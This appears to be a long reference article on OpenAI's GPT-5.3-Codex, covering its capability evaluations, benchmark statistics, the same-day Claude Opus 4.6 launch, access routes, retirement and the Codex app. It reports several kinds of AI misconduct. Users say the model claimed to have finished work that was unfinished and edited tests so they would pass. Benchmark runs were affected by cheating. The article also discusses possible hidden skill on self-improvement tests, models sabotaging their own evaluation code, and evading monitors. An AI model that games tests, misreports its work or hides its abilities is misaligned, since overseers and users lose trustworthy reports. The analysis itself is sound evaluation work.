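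OpenAI could have done the check Mowshowitz asked for in an afternoon. With scores this low, GPT-5.2-Codex can have solved only a few problems that its successor did not, and OpenAI could have read the newer model's reasoning on each of them. OpenAI described no such review in the card. The review would not have fully settled whether the model was hiding skill, because a model hiding a lot of skill would also fail problems that its predecessor had failed. To catch that, someone would have to read the other transcripts too and look for places where the model had found the cause and then given a different answer.

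In the same system card, OpenAI describes counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, so that it does not underestimate a cautious model's abilities. It describes no similar correction for the self-improvement tests.

### How later models did

OpenAI used both tests again for GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the new model scored slightly higher than the earlier models on Monorepo-Bench, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. GPT-5.5 also did not improve significantly on GPT-5.4 Thinking on the 41 research bugs. OpenAI rated neither model High. In one version of the card, the sentence that rules out High for GPT-5.5 names GPT-5.4 Thinking instead, apparently because someone copied it from that model's card.

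For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced both February tests with longer tasks, several of which require the model to improve another model. In one of them, the agent gets a single GPU and a program that trains a small language model, and tries to reach a target quality in less time. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

If the original program takes 60 minutes and the agent's version takes 30, the score is 50%. A slower version gets zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%. In another task, the agent has five hours to choose data and a training method to improve an existing small model at a subject such as mathematics. These tasks are much closer to a model building a model than anything OpenAI reported testing in February.

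GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up the small training run. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not show the model could design and operate a full-scale run. The models also tended to fall back on a narrow set of strategies when they chose their own training methods. METR, which looked at other test results and at incidents OpenAI had shared with it, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

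By September, models were solving most of the research bugs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a score of 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was still below the score it treats as a sign of High capability.

| Model | Monorepo-Bench | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 41 research bugs | Rated High? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Close to GPT-5.2-Codex | 5.8% | Not in its system card | No |
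| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Slightly below GPT-5.5 | Below 5.8% | About level with GPT-5.5 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Slightly above earlier models | Below 5.8% | 50.5% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not used | Not used | Above GPT-5.5 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not used | Not used | 78.05% | No |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the first release rated High, came nine months after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI changed its tests during that time, so no single score measures the progress between the two models.

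## Benchmark results and features

GPT-5.3-Codex showed no clear gain over GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's internal engineering tests. In the public benchmarks in the launch announcement, it scored barely higher than its predecessor on the main coding test but much higher on tests of working in a terminal and operating a desktop computer.

### What each benchmark asks of a model

In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent gets the code of a real software project and a description of a change, and has to edit the code so that the benchmark's tests pass. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The problems can take a professional hours or days, and many need edits to several files. OpenAI reported scores on the public part, which draws on 11 of the projects.

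Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a much smaller benchmark, with 89 tasks. Each task gives the agent a command line and a goal, such as building an old program from its source code or repairing a server's configuration. A script then checks whether the machine is in the right state.

OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can carry out office tasks on a computer, such as editing a spreadsheet, by looking at screenshots of the desktop. Humans score about 72%.

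SWE-Lancer consists of programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork. "IC" stands for individual contributor, meaning the model has to write the code itself. In other tasks, it chooses between proposals, as a manager would. "Diamond" is the public part of the benchmark.

GDPval covers knowledge work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as making a presentation or a spreadsheet. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

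### The scores at launch

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Gain over GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 0.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% | 13.3 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 64.7% | 38.2% | 37.9% | 26.5 points |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% | 5.4 points |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 70.9% | Not published | 70.9% | Unknown |

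OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, using its highest reasoning effort, xhigh, for every score except GPT-5.2's on GDPval, which used the next setting down. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched that score, despite its higher setting. OpenAI also reported a rise from 67.4% to 77.6% on a set of hacking challenges. On Terminal-Bench, The Decoder reported that the model scored 12 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day.

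OpenAI called the SWE-Bench Pro score a new industry high, but the gain over GPT-5.2-Codex is too small to mean anything by itself. The public set has 731 problems, according to *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on software engineering agents. If those problems are a random sample of similar work and the model tried each one once, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.568 × 0.432 ÷ 731) ≈ 0.018

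or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range around the score therefore runs from about 53% to 60%. The gain of 0.4 points amounts to three problems, 415 solved instead of 412.

Both models attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples, but still not precise enough to show that GPT-5.3-Codex is better. Suppose it solved everything its predecessor had solved and three problems more. If two equally good models differed on just three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. The new model may still be better at this kind of work, because the scores are also compatible with a real gain of a few points.

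The same formula gives a standard error of about 4.4 points for the Terminal-Bench score. The gain there is about 12 tasks, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OSWorld-Verified has more than 300 tasks, and luck could not plausibly explain its 26.5-point gain. The SWE-Lancer result is weaker evidence because it has only a couple of hundred tasks and the gain is much smaller.

### Why the gains were uneven

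The older model had the most room to improve on OSWorld-Verified, where it scored little more than half as well as people do. OpenAI wanted to turn Codex from a programming tool into an agent for general computer work, so it probably put more training into computer-use skills, although the announcement does not describe that training.

Small gains in reliability can also produce large gains on tasks with many steps. If a desktop task takes 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it, a success rate of 38.2% corresponds to an error on 4.7% of steps, and 64.7% to an error on 2.2%. Cutting the error rate per step by about half would therefore be enough to explain the whole improvement.

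SWE-Bench Pro tasks are also long, so greater reliability should have helped there too. It didn't, probably partly because many of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of them are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. Some tests accept only the exact class names that the project's programmers chose. A better programmer would be no more likely to guess those names, though a model that had memorised the project might know them.

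If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 415 tasks, so it would have solved 81% of the sound ones if it failed every broken task, but only 38% if it passed them all. Models can pass broken tasks, and Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) notes that the faults distort successes as well as failures. The true rate is probably closer to 81%, which would help explain why three OpenAI models finished within 1.2 points of one another.

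### Speed and token use

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex ran 25% faster for Codex users, which means the same output took 20% less time. It attributed the speedup to improvements in its infrastructure and in the software that runs the model, so the speedup is weak evidence of the model's ability.

OpenAI also claimed that the model needed fewer tokens than any earlier model to reach its coding scores. Its leadership said at the launch that GPT-5.3-Codex used less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks. This gain comes from the model itself, because it has to reach the answer in fewer steps.

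Generating half the tokens at 1.25 times the speed would take 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4 of the original time. But an agent also waits for programs to run. A ten-minute task with six minutes of generating text and four minutes of running tests would then take 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 minutes.

In an independent test in which agents extended 20 programs over 93 stages, the average time per stage fell by 54%, from 16.2 minutes with GPT-5.2-Codex to 7.5 minutes with GPT-5.3-Codex. The average cost fell by only 2%, from $3.21 to $3.14, possibly because an agent's bill includes the conversation it resends at every step, while OpenAI may have counted only the text the model generated.

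### Steering, progress updates and long runs

Steering lets a user send Codex a new instruction without stopping the task. Suppose someone asks for a faster search function and sees, five minutes in, that the agent is about to replace the project's database. The user can tell it to leave the database alone, and the agent continues with what it has already learned about the code. Without steering, the user has to interrupt the run, or wait for it to end and then ask Codex to undo the change.

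Steering requires the harness to insert the user's new message into the prompt between steps, and the model to follow it without losing track of the original task. At launch, Codex app users could turn steering on in the settings. OpenAI also had the model report its progress and main decisions more often, which makes steering more useful because users can only correct decisions they know about. Siqi Chen, an early user, called steering underrated and liked being able to redirect the agent immediately without risking an interruption to its session.

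To demonstrate that GPT-5.3-Codex could work on long tasks, OpenAI had it build two browser games. One was a new version of a racing game from the launch of the Codex app, and the other was about diving. The model worked on them over millions of tokens, using a prepared set of instructions for developing web games (a "skill") and generic follow-up messages such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game". OpenAI said the model could build complex games and apps from scratch over several days.

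Because the messages were so general, the model must have made many of the detailed design decisions itself. But the games are weak evidence of its reliability, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and did not say how many attempts had failed or what GPT-5.2-Codex would have made with the same messages.

"Millions of tokens" is also hard to interpret. An agent can reach that figure without filling its context window if the count includes the parts of the conversation that the harness resends, but it needs compaction many times if the count includes only new tokens. Working at this length wasn't new either, since OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) had already described that model as working coherently over millions of tokens in a single task.

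For ordinary websites, OpenAI compared one landing page made by GPT-5.3-Codex with one made by the older Codex model. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the price of a yearly plan as a discounted monthly price, while the older model showed the yearly total. GPT-5.3-Codex also included three customer quotes instead of one. These are sensible choices, but a single pair of pages can't show how often the model makes them.

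### Training the model not to undo users' edits

An agent working alongside a user can accidentally destroy the user's work. In the system card, OpenAI gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of harmless-sounding requests that can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. A hard reset in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, discards any edits the user has not saved as a commit. The default sandbox offers little protection because it lets the agent change files inside the current project, where the user's edits are.

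OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user and created a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 66% for earlier Codex models.

That is a large improvement, but a user with important unsaved work would still want a backup. OpenAI did not say how often the test situations arise in normal use, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often Codex destroys real work. The company also added instructions to the command-line tool that tell the agent to ask about conflicting edits before continuing, so users of that tool would benefit from both the instructions and the training. Blocking a few dangerous commands would also help, though an agent can delete or overwrite a file in many other ways.

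### What outsiders found

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included GPT-5.3-Codex since February 20, 2026. The model's 50% horizon is 6 hours 30 minutes, almost identical to GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes. At 80% reliability, its horizon is 47 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for GPT-5.2. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, one level below the setting OpenAI used for its launch scores.

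The gap between the two horizons comes from the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for GPT-5.3-Codex imply a β of about 0.65. On that curve, the model would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 24-hour tasks. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't describe how long the agent works.

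These estimates are rough. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its method, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5.3-Codex would mean roughly 3 to 13 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. So METR's results don't rule out a moderate improvement over GPT-5.2, but they give no evidence of one.

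Results were more favourable on the test with 93 stages, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed the core tests at 51.6% of stages, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 43.0% for GPT-5.2. But it passed every test at only 23.7% of stages, and it often wrote code that would be hard to maintain. In one program, a single function grew to 954 lines.

Vals AI's *GPT 5.3 Codex*, a page from an independent testing company, ranked the model second of 45 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It ranked third of 95 on LiveCodeBench, which also uses contest problems, and fifth of 55 on SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro. These are strong placings, but the contest problems are much shorter and more self-contained than most work on a large program. Vals AI also ran the model at xhigh effort, and recorded an average latency of about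 31 minutes.

Early users disagreed about how well the model handled vague requests. One tester said it filled in missing details much as he would have, and described runs of more than eight hours that stayed on track. Another went back to GPT-5.2 for any task that might be ambiguous. Tobias Lins said it was the first model to object to his plans and point out design flaws. Christopher Ehrlich complained that, like other models, it still said it had finished when it hadn't, and that it changed tests to make them pass. He got around this by having a program feed arbitrary inputs to the old and new versions of his code and check that the results matched.

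These accounts come from people who chose to post about a new product, and most had used it for only a few days. Ehrlich's complaint still matters for the long runs OpenAI advertised, because a user who leaves an agent alone for eight hours must rely on the tests to know whether the work is correct.

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

OpenAI, once the main supporter of SWE-Bench Pro, no longer recommends the benchmark. On February 23, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark whose tasks had leaked into models' training data. Hyrax reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on July 8, after the audit of the 731 public tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models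 copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

METR's test has too few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. eWeek reported in July 2026 that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

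## Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreements over safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership. Its coding agent, Claude Code, competes directly with Codex. Both companies published benchmark scores with their models, but the scores are harder to compare than they appear.

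### The week of the launches

OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex on Monday, February 2. VentureBeat called it a direct challenge to Claude Code, which had reached $1 billion in annualized sales by November 2025, six months after its general release. On Thursday the two companies released their models "within minutes of each other", according to a news roundup from the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Neither company's announcement gives an hour, but The Decoder's article on GPT-5.3-Codex already compared it with the "just-released" Opus 4.6.

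A VentureBeat story excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* calls the launches "synchronized" and says OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. The story also dates the launches to Wednesday, a day too early. Neither company explained the timing in its announcement, so it remains unknown whether one moved its launch to match the other's.

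OpenAI also introduced Frontier that week, a platform for companies to run many AI agents. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a DeepLearning.AI roundup, Frontier connects a company's separate tools and data so that its agents share context, and it limits what each agent may do. The first customers included Intuit, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. OpenAI declined to disclose a price. Uber was also using Claude Code in several departments, so it was a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

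Both companies then advertised during the Super Bowl on Sunday. Anthropic ran several satirical spots with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*. OpenAI was planning to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Altman called the spots "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the campaign wasn't about OpenAI. OpenAI used its slot to promote Codex instead of ChatGPT, which already had more than 800 million users.

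### A general model and a specialised one

OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex for coding and related work inside Codex. Opus 4.6 is a general model, which Anthropic also promoted for financial analysis, research and office documents. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on its website, through its API and on the major cloud platforms. From the first day, software companies could build it into their products and outside testers could run it in any harness, which was not yet possible with GPT-5.3-Codex.

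Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token context window, which Anthropic offered in beta. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding eight items hidden in about a million tokens of text, compared with 18.5% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Using the whole window was expensive. Opus 4.6 normally cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, but prompts over 200,000 tokens cost $10 and $37.50. For a reply of 4,000 tokens, the cost of one call would be:

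150,000-token prompt: 0.15 × $5 + 0.004 × $25 = $0.85

500,000-token prompt: 0.5 × $10 + 0.004 × $37.50 = $5.15

A hundred agent steps at the larger size would cost over $500 before caching discounts. At the same launch, Anthropic added automatic compaction to its API, which let developers keep prompts short.

Claude Code also gained agent teams, in which several agents work on parts of a project in parallel and coordinate with each other. For example, one might handle a website's pages while another handles the server behind them. Anthropic recommended teams for jobs that split into independent parts and mostly involve reading, such as reviewing a large codebase.

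The model could now decide when a problem needed long reasoning, and developers could choose among four effort levels. Anthropic warned that the model might overthink simple tasks at the default level, and suggested lowering the effort to medium when that happened.

### Which model scored higher

On launch day, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 65.4% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 led on OSWorld-Verified, with 72.7% to 64.7%.

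The OSWorld result is easier to accept. Both companies used the Verified version of the benchmark, though the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that Anthropic had to correct the name the day after the launch. Anthropic averaged five runs and allowed up to 100 actions per task. OpenAI published its effort setting but no limit on actions. If OpenAI set a tighter limit, that could explain part of the eight-point gap, which is unlikely to be due to luck. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 66.3%, so OpenAI's large improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex brought it roughly level with the model Anthropic was replacing.

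On Terminal-Bench, the two companies ran the same 89 tasks but almost certainly used different harnesses. Anthropic used Terminus-2, which can run models from any developer. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name a harness, but its earlier results strongly suggest that it used its own Codex command-line tool. OpenAI had reported 64.0% for the older GPT-5.2-Codex. When Anthropic tested that model, it got 64.7% with the Codex tool and 57.5% with Terminus-2. *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, a post on a personal blog, also identifies Codex as OpenAI's harness and warns against comparing the scores directly.

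OpenAI's own harness therefore added about 7 points to GPT-5.2-Codex's score. If it added as much to GPT-5.3-Codex's, the new model would have scored about 70% with Terminus-2 and still beaten Opus 4.6. But Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.05% with Terminus-2, about one task fewer than Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6. Vals AI's own list had no Opus 4.6 result above GPT-5.3-Codex's in June, so this lower score doesn't show that Opus is ahead.

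Opus 4.6 also did better with other harnesses. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reproduces entries from the official leaderboard, where each entry pairs a model with a harness.

| Source of the score | Harness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably Codex | 77.3% | – |
| Anthropic | Terminus-2 | – | 65.4% |
| Vals AI | Terminus-2 | 64.05% | – |
| Official leaderboard | SageAgent | 78.4% | – |
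| Official leaderboard | Droid | 77.3% | – |
| Official leaderboard | Simple Codex | 75.1% | – |
| Official leaderboard | Capy | – | 75.3% |

Scores also depend on the computing resources agents are given. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allowances. Agents scored 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the tightest. A small increase in resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability, but a large increase let agents solve problems they otherwise couldn't. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic guaranteed each task the resources the benchmark specifies and capped them at three times that amount. OpenAI did not describe the machines it used.

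Differences in harness and hardware could therefore account for the whole 12-point gap. The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex worked very well inside OpenAI's own product, but not that it was the better model for terminal work. Anthropic's launch scores didn't include a test of Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, which would have been the natural comparison.

In its announcement, Anthropic also claimed the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a lead of 0.7 points over GPT-5.2-Codex. Within minutes, OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

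The companies' main coding scores can't settle the matter, because Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI reported SWE-Bench Pro. For office work there is some indirect evidence in favour of Opus 4.6. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared models' work on 220 GDPval tasks without telling the graders which model had produced it. Opus 4.6 finished about 144 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.2. Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert into an expected win rate:

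1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

GPT-5.3-Codex had only matched GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's own version of the test, so it would probably have trailed Opus 4.6 as well.

Later testing dealt with some of these problems. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the computing resources for version 4.0 and dropped tasks that had become too easy. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which used one harness for every model, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 87.64% to 87.27% on October 1, a gap worth much less than one task. Opus 4.6 is now a legacy model, which Anthropic may retire as early as February 5, 2027, according to Dubach (2026).

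### Developers who tried both

Developers who used both models in February mostly found them close, with different strengths. Every, the publication behind the podcast with Sottiaux, tested them side by side for a day and found Codex faster and more reliable, while Opus could go further on hard problems. Austin Wallace thought GPT-5.3-Codex's code was more correct than Opus's but its plans were less detailed. He had Claude write the first plan, Codex criticise it and carry it out, and Claude check the result.

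Some accounts contradict each other. Tobias Lins, who liked the way GPT-5.3-Codex objected to his plans, complained that Opus built whatever he asked for. A developer who posts as deepfates gave both models a problem he had been working on all week, and said Codex agreed too readily so that it could start building, while Opus objected at the right moments. Thomas Ahle said Claude had been stuck for hours on a problem that Codex fixed in ten minutes. David Manheim considered Codex weaker and lazier than Opus, but said it used a fraction of the tokens.

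Each of these people tested a model together with its harness, on a different problem and with their own prompting habits. A developer with months of practice instructing Claude Code will also tend to get more out of Claude. The reports are therefore more useful as descriptions of how the two products felt to use than as a ranking, though they do count against any claim that one was clearly better for most programmers. Altman nevertheless promoted a post by the developer Craig Weiss, who said nearly all the best engineers he knew were switching from Claude to Codex.

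The loudest reaction concerned both releases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, describes a viral essay by Matt Shumer, head of the company OthersideAI. Shumer wrote that a developer could now describe a product and walk away while AI coded, tested and refined it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and pointed out that it gave no data on how often such software contained errors. Other developers told Nolan that they had been moving away from writing code by hand for months, and that the February models mainly made people outside programming notice the change.

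### Claude's work on its own tests

In its launch post, Anthropic made a claim much like OpenAI's: "We build Claude with Claude." Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said around the same time that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Claude Code is the tool around the model, though, and the system card describes work closer to the model itself.

Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests of its own abilities.

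Suppose a test of hacking skill keeps crashing halfway through, and an engineer asks the model to repair it. A model acting to hide its abilities could fix most of the crashes but leave those that affect the hardest tasks. Its low score would look like a lack of skill, and the company might release it with too few safeguards. The same could happen by accident if the model made a mistake and a hurried engineer approved the fix. Anthropic warned that teams under pressure may accept code they don't fully understand.

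Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. It considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because some of the tests for them may have relied on software that Claude had helped debug, and Anthropic did not list those tests. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs examined the model too, which provides a partial outside check. Anthropic's tests also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

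The same concern applies to GPT-5.3-Codex, which helped diagnose its own test results and wrote the classifiers that measured its performance with testers. OpenAI's announcement presented this only as a gain in speed. In Apollo Research's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, counting the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These scores don't show that the model is inclined to sabotage research, but its ability to do so makes careful review of its changes more important.

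Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would have kept private. He still wanted independent evaluators with real authority, because disclosing a weak process does not fix it.

### Disclosure and the decision to release

Anthropic's system card ran to 212 pages, plus a separate report of about 50 pages on sabotage risk, while OpenAI's card had 33. Anthropic's was longer partly because a general model needs a wider range of tests, but it also explained its methods in more detail. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported the harness, the machines and the 1,335 attempts behind the score. It later lowered three other scores slightly after finding more cases of cheating. OpenAI said more about the jobs its model had done during development, while Anthropic described little beyond its model's work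 on evaluations.

The extra detail also showed how much Anthropic's decision to release the model depended on judgment. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, stricter rules apply to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. The company instead relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might be close with powerful enough tools.

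Sixteen is a small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had disagreed, a random group of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Everyone in the survey also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the decision as ad hoc, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, called the criticism valid but asked why it didn't apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI. He was referring to OpenAI's judgment about the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no finished test for this and relied on indirect measurements.

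Calvin had a point, since both companies released their models after running out of tests that could settle the question. But Anthropic had limited the consequences of its answer. Its policy required a model past the threshold to have a certain level of security and a written case that the risks of sabotage were acceptably low. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic had promised to write the sabotage report whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published that report on February 10, five days after releasing the model to customers.

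## Where the model could be used, and the Codex app for Mac

GPT-5.3-Codex was at first available only inside Codex, to people with a paid ChatGPT plan, whereas developers could build Opus 4.6 into their own software on its launch day.

### What "only inside Codex" meant

Subscribers could use the model through the Codex desktop app, the command-line program, an extension for code editors and the web version. In each, they signed in with a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's own harness passed the work to the model.

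Developers could not yet use GPT-5.3-Codex through the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply, with a charge for every token. Without API access, a company could not use the model for a "fix this bug" button in its own product, and a testing firm could not run it on hundreds of problems in a harness of its choice.

OpenAI said at launch that it was "working to safely enable API access soon", but it did not say what the danger was. The most likely obstacle was cybersecurity, since this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in that category. Inside Codex, OpenAI knows which account sent a request and controls the harness. It can also send a suspicious request to GPT-5.2, or ask a security researcher to apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber program. With the API, the developer supplies the harness, and the user may be a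 customer of the developer whom OpenAI has never dealt with.

The delay was not unusual, though. GPT-5.2-Codex came out on December 18 and reached the API 27 days later, on January 14, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. GPT-5.3-Codex took 19 days. Either the safeguards for a High model were nearly ready at launch, or they were not the main cause of the delay.

### How access widened

On February 9, Altman announced that the model was rolling out in the code editors Cursor and VS Code and on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store their code. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, calls models on its users' behalf, which means OpenAI had let a few companies build on GPT-5.3-Codex about two weeks before other developers could.

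GitHub (2026) offered GPT-5.3-Codex to subscribers on four Copilot plans, in VS Code, on phones, on the command line and in its own coding agent. Companies on the two business plans had to switch it on first. On February 25, GitHub also made the model available on its website and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming tool.

The API opened on February 24. OpenAI set the price at $1.75 per million tokens of input and $14 per million of output, with a 90% discount on input that the server has cached. The context window is 400,000 tokens. The discount matters a great deal for agents. The 50-step task used earlier to explain caching sends 2.55 million tokens of input, of which only 100,000 are new, so its input would cost:

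No caching: 2.55 × $1.75 = $4.46

Perfect caching: 0.1 × $1.75 + 2.45 × $0.175 = $0.60

The output costs extra in both cases. Microsoft also began selling access through Foundry, its platform for businesses that build AI products, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

### Retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, nine days after the API opened. GitHub kept GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot much longer, because large companies can take months to review a model's security and don't want to start again every few weeks. On March 18 GitHub made it the first model guaranteed to stay for a year after launch, and said that from May 17 it would be the default for business customers that had not approved another model. GitHub also said, without giving a figure, that the model's code had a high "survival rate" at large companies, which presumably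 means that programmers kept much of it.

On June 2, OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from Codex for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT plan. In a thread on OpenAI's forum about the removal, several people said they had stayed with GPT-5.3-Codex after newer models came out because it understood their code better or used up less of their allowance. One wrote that they had been able to use it all day but now ran out of tokens in under two hours. A reply on the forum's behalf acknowledged that OpenAI should have given more notice, and suggested signing in with an API key and paying by the token.

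The thread doesn't show that most users preferred the older model, because people who are content with a change seldom post about it. The complaint about cost is plausible, however. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, nearly three times the older model's input price and more than twice its output price, although ChatGPT allowances may not follow API prices exactly.

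Three days after the removal, in GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026), Copilot users of GPT-5.2-Codex got the advice to switch to GPT-5.3-Codex.

In December 2026, whether someone can still use the model depends on how they pay for it.

| Route | Opened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with a ChatGPT plan | February 5 | Removed on June 2 |
| Copilot for businesses | February 9 | Guaranteed until February 4, 2027 |
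| API, including Codex with an API key | February 24 | Available until April 1, 2027 |

OpenAI announced the API shutdown on October 1 and recommends GPT-6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement. It gave developers six months' notice, twice the minimum it promises for Codex models. On September 29, OpenAI released the slightly newer GPT-6.1 Sol, also a general model, for complex coding and professional work. It costs $2 per million input tokens, so developers who move to it will pay only a little more for input than before.

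### The Codex app

The Codex app came out for Macs on February 2, three days before the model, and for Windows on March 4. OpenAI calls it "a command center for agents" in *Introducing the Codex app* (2026). After a few days of early access, Willison described it in his own *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) as a solid program that put a nice interface on what the command-line tool could already do. He found skills and scheduled tasks the most notable additions.

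Suppose a developer runs a website for booking tennis courts and has three jobs to hand out. The site shows the wrong time when the clocks change, the refund code has no tests, and customers want a link in their confirmation email that cancels a booking. For each job, the developer starts a thread, which is a separate conversation with an agent. All three agents begin work at the same time.

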